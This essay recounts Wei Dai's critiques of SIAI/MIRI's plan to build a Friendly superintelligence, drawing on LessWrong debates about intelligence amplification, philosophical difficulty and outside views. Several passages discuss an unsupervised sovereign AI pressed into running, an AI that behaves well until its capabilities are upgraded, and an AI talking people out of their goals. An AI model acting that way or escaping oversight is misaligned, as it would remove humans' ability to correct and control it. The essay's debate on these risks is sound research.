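# Wei Dai's critiques of the plan by SIAI and MIRI to build Friendly AI

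## What the Singularity Institute planned to do

Between 2011 and 2013 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, argued on the discussion site LessWrong that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) should give up its plan to build a Friendly AI. SIAI was a small American non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean a superintelligent AI designed to bring about outcomes that are good by human values. An Unfriendly AI is one whose goals are not good by those values, whether or not anyone intended harm. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which takes everything apart, including people, to make more of them. Dai agreed with Yudkowsky that such a machine would be a catastrophe, but disagreed with him about how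 to prevent one.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability as AI systems improve themselves or their successors. If one happens, the first system to go through it may surpass everything else on Earth. Its goals would then determine the future, and anyone who got them wrong would have no second attempt. Dai thought any attempt at Friendly AI should come after intelligence amplification (IA), which means making humans smarter, for example by embryo selection, drugs or brain emulation.

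Dai wrote the Crypto++ software library and in 1998 proposed b-money, a design for electronic cash that the Bitcoin white paper later cited. On LessWrong, Dai originated updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. Dai's objections to SIAI's plan go back to 2004, when Dai suggested in a message that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying human cognition in preparation for intelligence amplification. Dai quotes the message in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025).

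### "Someone" is us

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded SIAI in July 2000. Until 2006, the institute stated its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The mission seems to predate the fear that later motivated it. By Dai's account, Yudkowsky at first wanted to reach general AI as fast as possible because he believed it would have good goals by default, and he took up the later plan only after changing his mind.

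The AI researcher Ben Goertzel summarised the institute's reasoning in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). Suppose someone builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad rather than specialised abilities, and cannot prove that its architecture is Friendly. It will probably undergo a sudden intelligence explosion. The resulting superhuman system will probably not fit the complex and fragile system of human values, because the vast majority of possible minds do not. Goertzel agreed that the argument makes sense for anyone who accepts its premises, but he rejected them.

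For those who did accept them, a careful project had to succeed before the careless ones did. Yudkowsky drew the conclusion for SIAI in a video uploaded to Vimeo in 2011 (the recording date is unknown), parts of which a commenter transcribed under Dai's 2025 post. Yudkowsky described his job as first working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one. He gave the core of the institute's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us," and said that it also wanted to draw attention to the problem and encourage others to work on it.

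Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, gave a more guarded case in MIRI's *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (2013). He started from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's thesis that the general path our descendants follow over millions and billions of years matters most in expectation. Muehlhauser thought machine superintelligence was probably inevitable, in which case nearly all of our influence on the far future may have to pass through it. Beckstead suggested a five-step version of the argument. Muehlhauser thought its most dubious and least explored step was the claim that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to make machine intelligence turn out better. Dai's critique bears most on that step.

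This argument does not require MIRI to build the AI itself, and the institute's two leading figures disagreed about whether it should. In a footnote to the MIRI post, Muehlhauser wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI, whereas he was less confident that MIRI should attempt it. They compromised when they updated the bylaws in early 2013, which said that MIRI would do research, raise awareness, advise people around the world and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals". Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary, and noted that few people gave a non-profit much chance of being the first to build AI. But he would not rule out the attempt, because he worried that the world's elites would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, leaving too little time to develop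 the mathematics comfortably. The words "as necessary" do not specify who would judge the necessity or by what test.

### The October 2013 conversation

On October 27th, 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three people who doubted MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-CEO of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements with an edited and partly paraphrased transcript, so the wording below may not be exact.

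In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky asked what MIRI was doing and why. Yudkowsky answered that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it." The strategy was to bring together people who could map out the theoretical problems, and to find the money to pay them.

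He was less definite about where the AI would be built. "It doesn't, necessarily, have to be in MIRI's basement", he said, but it would have to come from a project that had, from the ground up, far more concern for safety than any AI project then showed. He had never had much hope of approaching a random AGI project thirty years later, just as it was about to destroy the world, and handing over results that would make its machine safe. MIRI was therefore gathering people to do the research themselves rather than to influence someone else's. This plan is looser than the one in the video, but it still calls for a particular kind of group to build the AI, and MIRI's recruits would be the natural members of that group.

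Much of the day's discussion was about whether safety had to come first in the design. Yudkowsky argued that it did, because an AI that rewrites its own code can introduce an error that permanently warps its purpose, which makes each such change a potentially critical failure. Testing offers limited reassurance. A system may behave well ten thousand times in simulation, but its first run in the real world comes from a different distribution, and becoming superintelligent would alter conditions that no earlier test had varied. Muehlhauser added that an AI with almost the right values might be worth nothing. One that got everything right except consciousness, for example, would deliver none of the value rather than 99 percent of it.

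The visitors accepted parts of this argument. Amodei agreed that the point about near misses was logically consistent within its assumptions. But according to MIRI's summary, he and Steinhardt found it implausible that an AI would go wrong in the way Yudkowsky feared, for instance by tiling the universe with smiling faces because its makers had used smiles as a stand-in for happiness. Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety work was done, the later in the process builders could add safety. Karnofsky wanted to postpone the hardest philosophical problems until more advanced AI tools could help with them. Yudkowsky replied that development might go too fast by then, and that tools strong enough to help might not be safe.

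### Why a small team

Karnofsky also told Yudkowsky that the problem was too big for him and his team. He said it needed "to become a field like string theory", with a decentralised community of brilliant academics, and that MIRI should try to make that happen. Yudkowsky said he would find this much more attractive if he could picture a way for everyone to know how to build a Friendly AI without anyone having known how to build an AGI five years earlier.

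That reply rested on Yudkowsky's view that about 10 percent of Friendly AI research was specifying the AI's goals and the other 90 percent was building an AI at all, to an unusually rigorous standard. Publishing all of it would therefore mostly mean publishing instructions for AGI, which a less careful group could follow without doing the work on goals. Muehlhauser concluded in the Open Philanthropy transcript that the question was less whether to engage academia than how much of the work could safely be public. Karnofsky thought secrecy was less necessary, because he believed people had often recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back until they were ready.

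In 2011, Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with SIAI, gave another reason on LessWrong for organising a small team. Commenters quoted his remarks again in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Shulman expected a good team to adopt very high standards of proof and to recognise its own limits and biases. He wrote that one of the main purposes of organising a small team was to have one that could "actually stop and abandon a line of research" if nobody could show the design to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire". Shulman presumably thought stopping would be harder for a company, which would disappoint its investors, or for a research field, where nearly everyone would have to agree. A dozen people who share a standard could drop a design as soon as it failed, although they might not do so after years of work.

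The same people would also have to decide when to run the AI. In October 2013, Yudkowsky said that in a mature theory of Friendly AI, humans would check many parts of the system during development and press "the big green Run button" once a well-defined calculation showed that further supervision would do worse than letting it run. MIRI later called this kind of system a sovereign AI, one that acts on its own judgment to shape the whole future. In a comment on *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, Dai described the plan as one for a small team with "potentially just 1 philosopher".

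Muehlhauser himself raised the question of how a team at a non-profit could build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an AGI, and called the objection quite reasonable. Yudkowsky answered that he did not really think in those terms, and that he saw the problem and tried to pull resources toward it.

### The 2025 dispute over what the plan was

In late 2025, Dai reopened the debate with five arguments that the plan had been a bad one even given what people knew at the time. The first dispute was over whether MIRI had ever had such a plan. Dai's post originally described it as a plan "to build a Friendly AI to take over the world", a description that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, did not recognise. Habryka had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and he recalled that their strategy had always centred on making technical progress on alignment,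 creating a large public field that could contribute, and improving the sanity of the people who would make the key decisions about AGI. He acknowledged that he knew much less about the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential by default.

Dai replied that the post was about a debate more than twelve years old, from before Habryka's time with MIRI. That answers only part of the objection, because Habryka had found the same strategy in the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays from the late 2000s.

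Other commenters looked for documents; one found the video, and another pointed to *Creating Friendly AI*, a design document Yudkowsky wrote in 2001. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, found Muehlhauser's footnote about "a functional equivalent". Taylor also said that MIRI's later interest in task AI, which would only carry out particular tasks set by its operators, suggested that MIRI had at least encouraged others to think about using AI to take decisive control. Habryka saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever was going to build such a system anyway. Taylor did not insist that MIRI had meant to take control alone, and thought it hard for outsiders to know how much leverage the institute believed it had.

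Dai and Habryka each gave some ground. Dai replaced the disputed words, and the post now describes a plan "to build a world-altering Friendly AI" and dates it to about 2013, which the version Habryka quoted did not do. Dai remarked in a footnote that what had been common knowledge on LessWrong twelve years earlier now took hard-to-find evidence to establish. After rereading the old threads, Habryka was more convinced that there had been a real strategic debate, in which a number of people argued for just going and building the AI. But he also pointed to a passage in which Yudkowsky said he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than augmenting humans, and that he "may switch jobs" if a better technique turned up.

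Muehlhauser's statements in 2013 also support Habryka's memory. He told the October 2013 meeting that for most of its history MIRI had worked on strategy research, community-building and rationality training. *Greetings from the Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2013), from a few months earlier, counts spreading rationality and effective altruism among MIRI's indirect efforts to improve the outcome, and gives this as part of the reason for creating the Center for Applied Rationality. Someone who watched MIRI staff work from week to week would have made a list close to Habryka's. This does not contradict the video, because an institute can spend years recruiting and teaching people for a project it has not yet begun.

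Dai has the stronger case on the narrower question. SIAI's original purpose was to build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky stated that purpose in a video still in circulation in 2011, and in 2013 he was still talking about MIRI, or something very like it, building one. Habryka has a point about the phrase "take over the world", which none of these statements uses. The Run button comes close in substance, since a superintelligence that nobody supervised any longer would control the world. But nobody in the 2025 thread cited a statement on whether MIRI would have asked anyone's permission before pressing the button.

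It is also unclear when the plan lapsed. One participant, who came into the field around 2011, placed the original plan within three years of 2004 and had since thought of the sovereign AI more as a thought experiment for testing designs. Another tentatively dated a deliberate switch to a more limited AI to around 2016. Dai guessed that different people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the most eager to be personally involved in building a world-altering AI and the most influential. Muehlhauser's account of the bylaws supports at least the first part of that guess.

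## Arguments from the task: too hard for unenhanced humans, and costly to attempt

Dai set out the main argument in a July 2011 LessWrong post about how to nudge the future towards a good outcome. He started from the premise, which SIAI shared, that humanity will sooner or later want at least one Friendly superintelligence, because without one either an unfriendly superintelligence will eventually appear or civilisation will collapse. The remaining question is whether to try to build the AI from scratch now or first make smarter people and leave the job to them.

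Whether to push for AI first depends on how hard it is to build a Friendly AI. If it takes at least ten people with IQs of 200, there is no point in trying AI first. Nobody knew the real requirement, but Dai reasoned that there must be a level of intelligence below which builders have a negligible chance of making a Friendly AI, and a level below which they cannot make an unfriendly one. It would be surprising if the two levels coincided, and the Friendly level is probably higher, since a Friendly AI is still an AI and its builders have to solve that problem too. Humans seem at best just barely past the level for unfriendly AI, so they are probably below the level for Friendly AI.

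This supports the order of the two thresholds much better than any particular distance between them. The argument depends almost entirely on the words "just barely", for which Dai offered only intuition. One commenter remarked that humans seem just barely smart enough for many things, especially around the time those things first become possible. If so, feeling near the limit of our abilities is a poor guide to where that limit is.

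Dai also considered the risk that people trying to build a Friendly AI would accidentally build an unfriendly one. Dai expected this risk to rise with the builders' intelligence and then fall, presumably because unintelligent builders cannot make a superintelligence at all, while very intelligent ones can either make it Friendly or recognise that they can't and stop. Dai thought the risk was high for humans as they are, which puts us somewhere near the peak. If the risk is still rising at our level, a modest gain in intelligence would make an accident more likely, which is a problem for any programme of making people smarter.

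Dai thought cloning or embryo selection could produce many more people as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann, a level Dai equated with an IQ of 180 or more. Until those children grew up, anyone who cared about the outcome would try to delay all significant AI projects. Drugs, neurosurgery and brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software) were other ways to enhance intelligence. Dai expected a disaster on this route to be milder, because enhanced humans would probably leave a future that still partly reflected human values.

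### AI first or smarter people first

Yudkowsky had argued for the opposite order in a 2008 paper on AI and global risk. He suggested that enhancing a brain might be like inflating a bird to the size of a 747, and building an AI like building the 747. If AI is far harder than enhancement, working on Friendly AI does no harm, because the enhanced humans arrive first. If AI is easier, waiting for enhanced humans could be fatal. Holding back would therefore help only in a small range of cases.

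Dai replied with a case from that range that he thought plausible, in which unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancement and Friendly AI is much harder. In that case, attempting Friendly AI would take resources away from enhancement and make unfriendly AI more likely to come first. Dai therefore rejected Yudkowsky's claim that a failed attempt would mean "no harm done."

Another commenter objected that enhancement would be too slow. If humans can build an unfriendly AI at all, the commenter argued, economic and political pressure will probably make them do so within a few decades, before a generation of geniuses could grow up. Dai answered that Friendly AI would probably also come too late, since it is at least as hard as unfriendly AI, whereas the difficulty of making smarter humans has no logical connection with the difficulty of AI and might be much lower. This is one of Dai's better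 points, though it shows only that enhancement could come before unfriendly AI, not how likely that is.

Other commenters attacked the idea of a threshold. They argued that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and that knowledge accumulates, which is how the same species invented both windmills and space shuttles. They also argued that people of modest ability can do science, only more slowly. Another commenter listed advances of the last 500 years, such as probability theory, utility theory and a formal theory of causality, and expected another 500 years of similar progress to take humans well past what general AI requires.

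Dai doubted that every population capable of building windmills would eventually build space shuttles, but his main reply was to limit the period to 100 years. If AI takes longer than that, enhanced or emulated humans will probably arrive first anyway, so nobody has to choose whether to wait for them. Within 100 years, knowledge has less time to make up for the builders' limited ability. The reply is fair, but it changes the claim from whether unenhanced humans can build Friendly AI at all to whether they can do so before somebody less careful builds AI.

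In September 2013, Muehlhauser estimated that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, provided that they worked on the right problems and were not racing against unfriendly AI. The second condition is a large concession, since that race was SIAI's reason for acting at all. But Muehlhauser disputed that enhancing intelligence was the remedy. If such people failed, he expected it to be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either improves with IQ beyond about 140. He also expected any powerful enhancement technology to spread widely and speed up science in general, and he leaned towards the view that a slower-growing world has a better chance of getting Friendly AI.

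Instead of asking whether a team with IQs of 150 could succeed, a commenter suggested asking how often the team would be right when it believed it had built a Friendly AI, and whether a team with IQs of 200 would be right more often. In 2011, someone had similarly asked Dai for evidence that researchers of von Neumann's ability would do much better. Dai had none, but expected such researchers at least to notice if the risk was unacceptable and to look for a more indirect approach.

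### Three ways to give an AI philosophy

In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013), Dai argues that the problems a Friendly AI would raise can largely be foreseen already, whereas some other critics of MIRI said that nobody could yet foresee them. He writes that "they all look superhumanly difficult", some because they are hard in themselves and others because they allow no trial and error.

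Dai was describing an AI that takes over the universe in order to waste as little of its potential value as possible. Such an AI has to know which arrangements of matter are valuable, and that requires a full solution to moral philosophy, which depends on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics, among other fields. The AI also needs sound decision theory, epistemology and philosophy of mathematics, or it may keep making the same mistakes forever. One commenter would have settled for an AI that makes people on Earth better off and leaves the rest of the universe for later. Dai asked how it would stop people from running private simulations of hell. The commenter thought it would need power over people for that, but not over the universe. It would still have to know what to forbid, so the smaller goal avoids less of the philosophy than one might hope.

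Dai saw three ways for the builders to deal with this, and thought a real design might mix them.

The builders of a normative AI would solve the philosophical problems themselves and code in the answers. Philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries and made slow progress. The builders would also have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might face until the end of the universe.

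A black-box metaphilosophical AI uses the minds of one or more human philosophers to answer such questions, but its builders do not understand what "doing philosophy" consists of. (Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical problems get solved.) Dai objected that people cannot easily test or debug something they do not understand. The designs Dai had seen also seemed to need superhuman power before they could produce any philosophy, so nobody could test them safely, and it was unclear what would keep them harmless until then.

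A white-box metaphilosophical AI does philosophy by running an explicit algorithm that its builders wrote and understand. They could increase its power slowly and check whether its philosophy improved. Dai thought this might be the most promising approach, partly because so few people had tried it that there was no strong evidence against it, though he saw no visible progress on it either. One commenter doubted that it was a separate option. The commenter argued that philosophers reject conclusions in ethics because those conclusions offend their values, rather than by following a rule of inference, so an algorithm that reasoned as they do would need those values first.

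Another commenter proposed deferring the philosophy. The builders would define the AI's goal as the output of a program containing emulated human researchers. The AI would protect this definition, and the world, long before it knew what the program would output, so the researchers could take as long as they liked. The builders would have to solve only decision theory, powerful optimisation and perhaps emulation. Dai objected that such an AI would need superhuman power just to run the emulations, and that humans could hardly build it correctly on the first try. The commenter replied that humans would develop and test the emulations beforehand, and could test the AI on simpler programs.

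Dai admitted misunderstanding the proposal but raised a timing problem. Someone, perhaps Carl Shulman, had argued that crude emulations or brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before faithful emulations, so a Friendly AI that depended on faithful ones would come too late. Dai found this fairly convincing. The argument also weakens Dai's own programme, which included emulation as one route to smarter humans. Cloning and embryo selection remain as other routes, but a child conceived in 2013 would be only about 21 in 2035, the year a MIRI colleague recalled as Yudkowsky's median date for general AI.

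Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist whose designs Dai had cited as examples of the black-box approach, defended them in the comments. He said the designs could work with human-level or even weaker abilities, so people could test them early. He asked Dai to imagine being an AI overseen by a superintelligent alien, and argued that Dai could serve the alien quite well by acquiring resources, doing nothing it would find terrible and leaving it in control. Dai agreed, but only while the servant was no smarter than the master. He argued that if the alien upgraded his mind, a subtle misunderstanding of its values could become disastrous, and his good behaviour before the upgrade would be weak evidence that he was safe after it. Christiano answered that a slightly weaker version of the AI would normally notice such a flaw before a stronger one could exploit it, and could warn the overseer.

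Dai and Christiano ended up agreeing more about what to do than about how hard the problem was. Dai would run a black-box design only under time pressure. Christiano agreed that without such pressure the safest course would involve no AI at all, perhaps for a very long time, and he described the black-box design as more like a form of cognitive enhancement. But he thought Dai was overconfident. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at less than 10 percent, expected to have years to experiment, and thought that anyone who says "surely" about an unprecedented situation has the burden of proof. Dai's survey of designs does not meet that burden. It shows that three broad approaches had serious gaps in 2013, when hardly anyone had worked on them, but it does not show that people of ordinary intelligence could not close those gaps.

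### Oracles and defences

In the comments on Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested an alternative to both building a Friendly AI and breeding geniuses. Like Dai, the researcher doubted that anyone could finish a Friendly AI in time, and hoped to steer the first general AIs towards being oracles, which only answer questions. People could experiment with an oracle, and it might persuade the world to take the danger seriously. Dai thought an oracle would be easy to turn into an unfriendly AI but hard to turn into a Friendly one, because the builders would still have to solve ethics.

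Nick Szabo, who like Dai had proposed a form of digital money, thought discussing AI goals was useless and wanted people to work on computer security. He argued that if property rights were as secure as good encryption, an AI's goals would not matter. Dai had once believed something similar and had started the Crypto++ library partly for that reason. Dai's *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) gives two reasons for the change of mind. First, attackers have the advantage in every branch of security except cryptography, and even dedicated security software such as OpenSSH has had vulnerabilities. Second, a complete defence would have to stop an AI from using persuasive but false arguments to talk people out of their own goals. Nobody can define that kind of security without saying what a person's goals are, which leads back to the problem of Friendliness.

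### How an attempt could do harm

Dai also thought that trying to build a Friendly AI would do harm even if the team never built anything. Many people are competitive, and a Friendly AI project gives them another motive to build their own AI. Ideas and code leak to groups that care less about safety. It is also hard to campaign for a delay in AI while trying to build one. In the comments on *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, Dai added that work on Friendly AI shortens the time until general AI, which makes it harder to enhance humans first, and complained that MIRI had not adequately taken this into account.

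In 2011 Dai had suggested that researchers limit the damage by avoiding "dual use" topics, those that help equally with unfriendly AI. Metaethics and metaphilosophy looked safe, while decision theory and logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical claims one has not yet proved) looked less safe. By the time of the *AI Risk and Opportunity* thread, Dai doubted that researchers could keep to such a rule, because they cannot easily tell in advance which problems are safe and find it hard to stop once they have begun. Dai had come to worry about decision theory and was still having trouble giving it up. The problems are also connected. A researcher who starts with what humanity would want on reflection has to ask what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to logical uncertainty.

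Muehlhauser replied that he and Yudkowsky both agreed with these points, and that Yudkowsky seemed "pretty set on only doing a basement-style FAI team". This puzzled Dai, because SIAI was by then encouraging its research associates to publish openly. Muehlhauser said that open work had benefits as well as drawbacks. Vladimir Nesov, a regular LessWrong contributor, argued that a closed project would probably never get started without a body of open theory to attract talented people, and that the theory was then so undeveloped that it was too early to stop working openly. Dai thought this assumed that a closed project would eventually follow. If humans should never attempt to build Friendly AI without enhancement, open research has the same drawbacks and much less benefit.

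Suppose, using invented numbers, that enhanced humans have a 30 percent chance of arriving before general AI if no one attempts Friendly AI. An attempt has a 2 percent chance of succeeding directly. If it fails, its side effects will have cut the chance that enhanced humans arrive in time to 25 percent. Suppose also that things end well only if the attempt succeeds or enhanced humans arrive in time and build a Friendly AI. Whether the attempt improves the odds of a good outcome then depends on how likely enhanced humans who arrive in time are to build one.

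| | Enhanced humans succeed half the time | Enhanced humans succeed one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt | 0.30 × 0.5 = 15% | 0.30 × 0.1 = 3% |
| Attempt | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 14.25% | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 4.45% |

In the left-hand column, the attempt lowers the chance of a good outcome, even though it might succeed and cause no accident. To avoid lowering that chance, the team would need a direct chance of success of nearly 3 percent. In the right-hand column, the same attempt is worth making.

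Dai and Nesov disagreed in much this way. Nesov granted that trying might raise the danger within any given number of years, but thought it lowered the chance of never solving the problem. From memory, he put that chance at about 97 percent without research before emulation and 95 percent with it. He also accepted that if a second round with enhanced or emulated humans had a decent chance and the first did not, it would be right to sacrifice the first. But he saw little hope in the second round either, because he thought somebody would probably win that race by building an unfriendly AI quickly. Dai's side-effects argument therefore shows that a small chance of success is not enough to justify an attempt. Showing that the attempt does net harm would also require an estimate of how well enhancement would go, and the estimates on both sides were guesses.

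### Whether some safety effort beats less

Muehlhauser offered another defence in a September 2013 thread about how to keep a Friendly AI team sane. Dai had argued that every reasonable safeguard would multiply the project's cost and slow it down relative to careless rivals. Muehlhauser said he had always thought Friendly AI extremely hard, and that MIRI's value probably did not lie in building one first. But he asked whether, even if the problem was that hard, Dai wouldn't prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort in it to one with 40.

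Dai was not sure, because an AI with no interest in humans would kill everyone, but one that is almost Friendly might keep people alive in misery. Goals that produce suffering are close in design to goals that produce happiness. Muehlhauser accepted the point and thought the key questions were how much an attempt at Friendly AI raises the probability of such an outcome and how much of that risk people should accept. His own remark a month later, that an AI with almost the right values might be worth nothing, also fits badly with counting safety in points, because extra points are plainly worth having only if a partial success is better than none. Dai thought it might be more useful to study how to make a not-quite-Friendly AI as safe as possible, in case people had to use one to prevent something worse, and noted that this was not MIRI's focus.

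Muehlhauser suspected that Dai's real worry was that MIRI would become locked into its mission. He did not believe that even Yudkowsky would go ahead if the evidence of danger mounted. Dai was less worried about Yudkowsky than about the other people MIRI was drawing in. Workshop participants might come to enjoy the problems for their own sake and keep working on them even after the work turned out to help general AI. Dai asked how MIRI would get everyone to stop if it ever decided that the work was a mistake. A growing public field could not drop a line of research as easily as Shulman's small team could. Muehlhauser's only answer in the thread was to pass on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them talk in person. Dai agreed, but warned that Yudkowsky was much better than Dai at arguing in real time.

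Neither side claimed to know how hard Friendly AI was. Dai had written in 2011 that without formal tools for this kind of uncertainty, people could hardly do more than improve slightly on gut instinct. Muehlhauser hoped to do better by attempting the work. In the Open Philanthropy transcript, he said that MIRI had moved from strategy to technical research in 2013 in large part because he expected some strategic insights to come only from doing the research. MIRI might learn how difficult the mathematics and philosophy were, what sort of researchers it needed, and which problems to keep secret. When Dai asked in September what MIRI had learned so far, Muehlhauser replied that it had learned very little because it had started only recently. Dai thought this was a risky way to find out, since the same research that would measure the difficulty might also bring unfriendly AI closer.

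## Arguments from the record: unsolved philosophy and overconfidence

It is possible to judge a project without knowing how hard its task is, by looking at how similar projects have turned out. Forecasters call this the outside view, and the inside view works from the details of the project itself. The past cases that someone treats as similar are the reference class. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (August 2013), Dai judged a future Friendly AI team by the history of philosophy. The argument starts from Shulman's hope that a small, careful team would abandon any design it could not show to be safe:

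1. A careful team will run its AI only if the design meets very high standards of proof.
2. Philosophers have taken many steps in the right direction, but they agree on a final answer to virtually no significant problem.
3. A Friendly AI design makes many philosophical assumptions, some of them without anyone noticing, and running the AI may fix them forever.
4. The team therefore cannot expect to meet its own standard.

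If people can foresee this, Dai asked, why aim for it now? A team would have to either stop, after years of research that might help others build an unfriendly AI, or relax the standard and run the AI on philosophy it had not established.

Dai had taken little interest in the outside view, because LessWrong users mostly argued about whether it ruled out an intelligence explosion. Dai thought it obviously could not, and that even a small probability of one justified far more preparation. But a team that wants to prove its design safe needs something close to certainty, and a poor record is a much better argument against near-certainty than against a small chance. Yudkowsky himself had written that the outside view wins on "a barrel of causally similar problems" where people tend to be too optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common. Dai asked whether anyone thought this rule was wrong or did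 not apply here.

Suppose a design depends on ten philosophical answers, and the team has an independent 90 percent chance of being right about each. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. To be 90 percent sure of the whole set, the team would need to be about 99 percent sure of each answer. This calculation is too pessimistic if the answers tend to be right or wrong together, or if the AI can recover from some errors. Yudkowsky hoped for some recovery. Coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster, included a way to detect errors in the design's own assumptions.

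### Whether the record is fair to philosophy

One commenter objected that the record reflects a selection effect. When people solve a philosophical problem, they usually reclassify it as science, so only the unsolved problems remain in philosophy. Galileo, Descartes and Newton all thought of themselves as philosophers.

The philosopher David Chalmers had considered this objection, and the thread quotes his answer. The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked about 1,000 professional philosophers thirty important questions. On the major questions, they typically split between 50-50 and 70-30, once Chalmers set aside agnostics and intermediate answers. He granted that the big questions of the moment are bound to be the unanswered ones, and that physicists disagree about string theory too. A fair test would take the big questions of 1611, 1711 and so on, in philosophy and in the sciences, and measure how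 far later experts came to agree about them. Nobody can run those surveys now, but Chalmers predicted much less agreement in philosophy than in the sciences.

The closest thing to such a test covers only eleven years. Chalmers and David Bourget repeated the survey in 2020, with 100 questions and about 1,800 respondents. Support for compatibilism, the view that free will is possible even if physics determines everything we do, was about 59 percent both times. Support for moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, rose from about 56 to 62 percent. The two surveys sampled somewhat different groups, but neither result looks much like philosophers converging on an answer.

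Dai replied that the problems that had left philosophy were mostly ones whose solutions people could check by mathematical proof or experiment. The problems in a Friendly AI design did not seem to be of that kind, so Dai saw no obvious reason to count those successes. The commenter doubted that anyone can generally tell in advance which problems will be easy. For instance, cognitive science would be even harder if the brain had been only a conduit for the soul.

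MIRI was in effect betting that it could make its problems checkable. Muehlhauser said most of them were still philosophical, but he expected researchers to turn them into mathematics, as Claude Shannon had done with the concept of information. Another LessWrong user had offered two examples of philosophy already turned into mathematics, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction. In the first, an agent updates its probabilities on evidence and chooses the action with the best expected result. The second predicts data by weighing every computable hypothesis, giving more weight to simpler ones. Dai thought both had looked really good at first but had later turned out to be incomplete or not quite right.

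I find this the most telling part of Dai's case.

A proof can show that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions capture what people wanted. Yudkowsky agreed, writing in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that safety depends mostly on "proving the right thing", and that the vast majority of goals that look plausible at first would kill everyone even if the team proved them stable.

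Muehlhauser had a different reason for discounting the record. He thought philosophers were bad at philosophy. In *Philosophy*, he complained that many of them think their subject is supposed to be useless, and that most do not understand the basics. His *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn’t* cites scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People with graduate training in philosophy averaged 1.32 out of 3, below a crowd waiting for fireworks by the Charles River (1.53) and well below a LessWrong meetup (2.69). But scores on three puzzles with known answers are poor evidence about who would do better on unsolved problems. And if years of training leave philosophers as prone to bias as everyone else, a Friendly AI team has less reason to trust its own training.

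### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought that philosophical problems are hard in a different way from predicting a protein's structure. He expected the real answer to fit on a page or less once someone cleared up the confusion. Dai replied that a short answer can still be hard to find. The answer to whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science, is just yes or no. The hard part is showing that an answer is correct, and Dai did not think anyone knew how to do that in philosophy. He thought people could gain confidence in an idea only very slowly, by trying and failing to find flaws in it. Predicting protein structure has since turned out to be the easier problem. AI systems largely solved it around 2020, with the help of a large database of known structures to learn from and test against.

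Yudkowsky had implied in a private message that he had found the true answers on free will, the nature of truth, and whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Dai accepted his answer about the tree, which seemed to be the standard one, but had strong reservations about the other two. Dai could not see how Yudkowsky could be so confident, given the history of philosophy.

Yudkowsky answered that he did not see other philosophers as being in his reference class. They thought, talked and approached problems in ways he would never consider, and those who could not agree on free will seemed to him "like entirely different sorts of creatures". Gary Drescher was an exception, because he had reached the same view of free will as Yudkowsky. If Drescher had already spent decades on another of Yudkowsky's problems, using the methods Yudkowsky meant to use, even that single case would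 make Yudkowsky nervous.

Dai asked who else belonged in the class. The inventors of utilitarianism, Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction had all missed problems that others later found in their ideas. Dai had independently come up with some of the same decision theory as Yudkowsky, so perhaps Dai belonged there too. Drescher, when Dai last discussed the subject with him, was not highly confident in the approach to decisions that Dai and Yudkowsky had both pursued, and was still looking for alternatives. So Drescher, the one person Yudkowsky had accepted as a peer, was less sure than Yudkowsky about a question on which, in Dai's view, free will depends.

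Someone with a new method can reasonably discount the failures of people who used old ones, but nearly everyone who has believed they had solved a philosophical problem could have said the same. Someone who puts himself in a reference class of one has almost no chance of learning that he is overconfident. In an earlier exchange, Dai had pointed out that a typical donor to MIRI has no inside view of the problem and has to rely on the record. Yudkowsky replied that the record could just as well favour him, since scientific research rarely backfires completely. The outside view does not determine whether to compare the work to past philosophy or to scientific research, and Dai chose philosophy because he judged, from an inside view, that it is the hardest part of the work.

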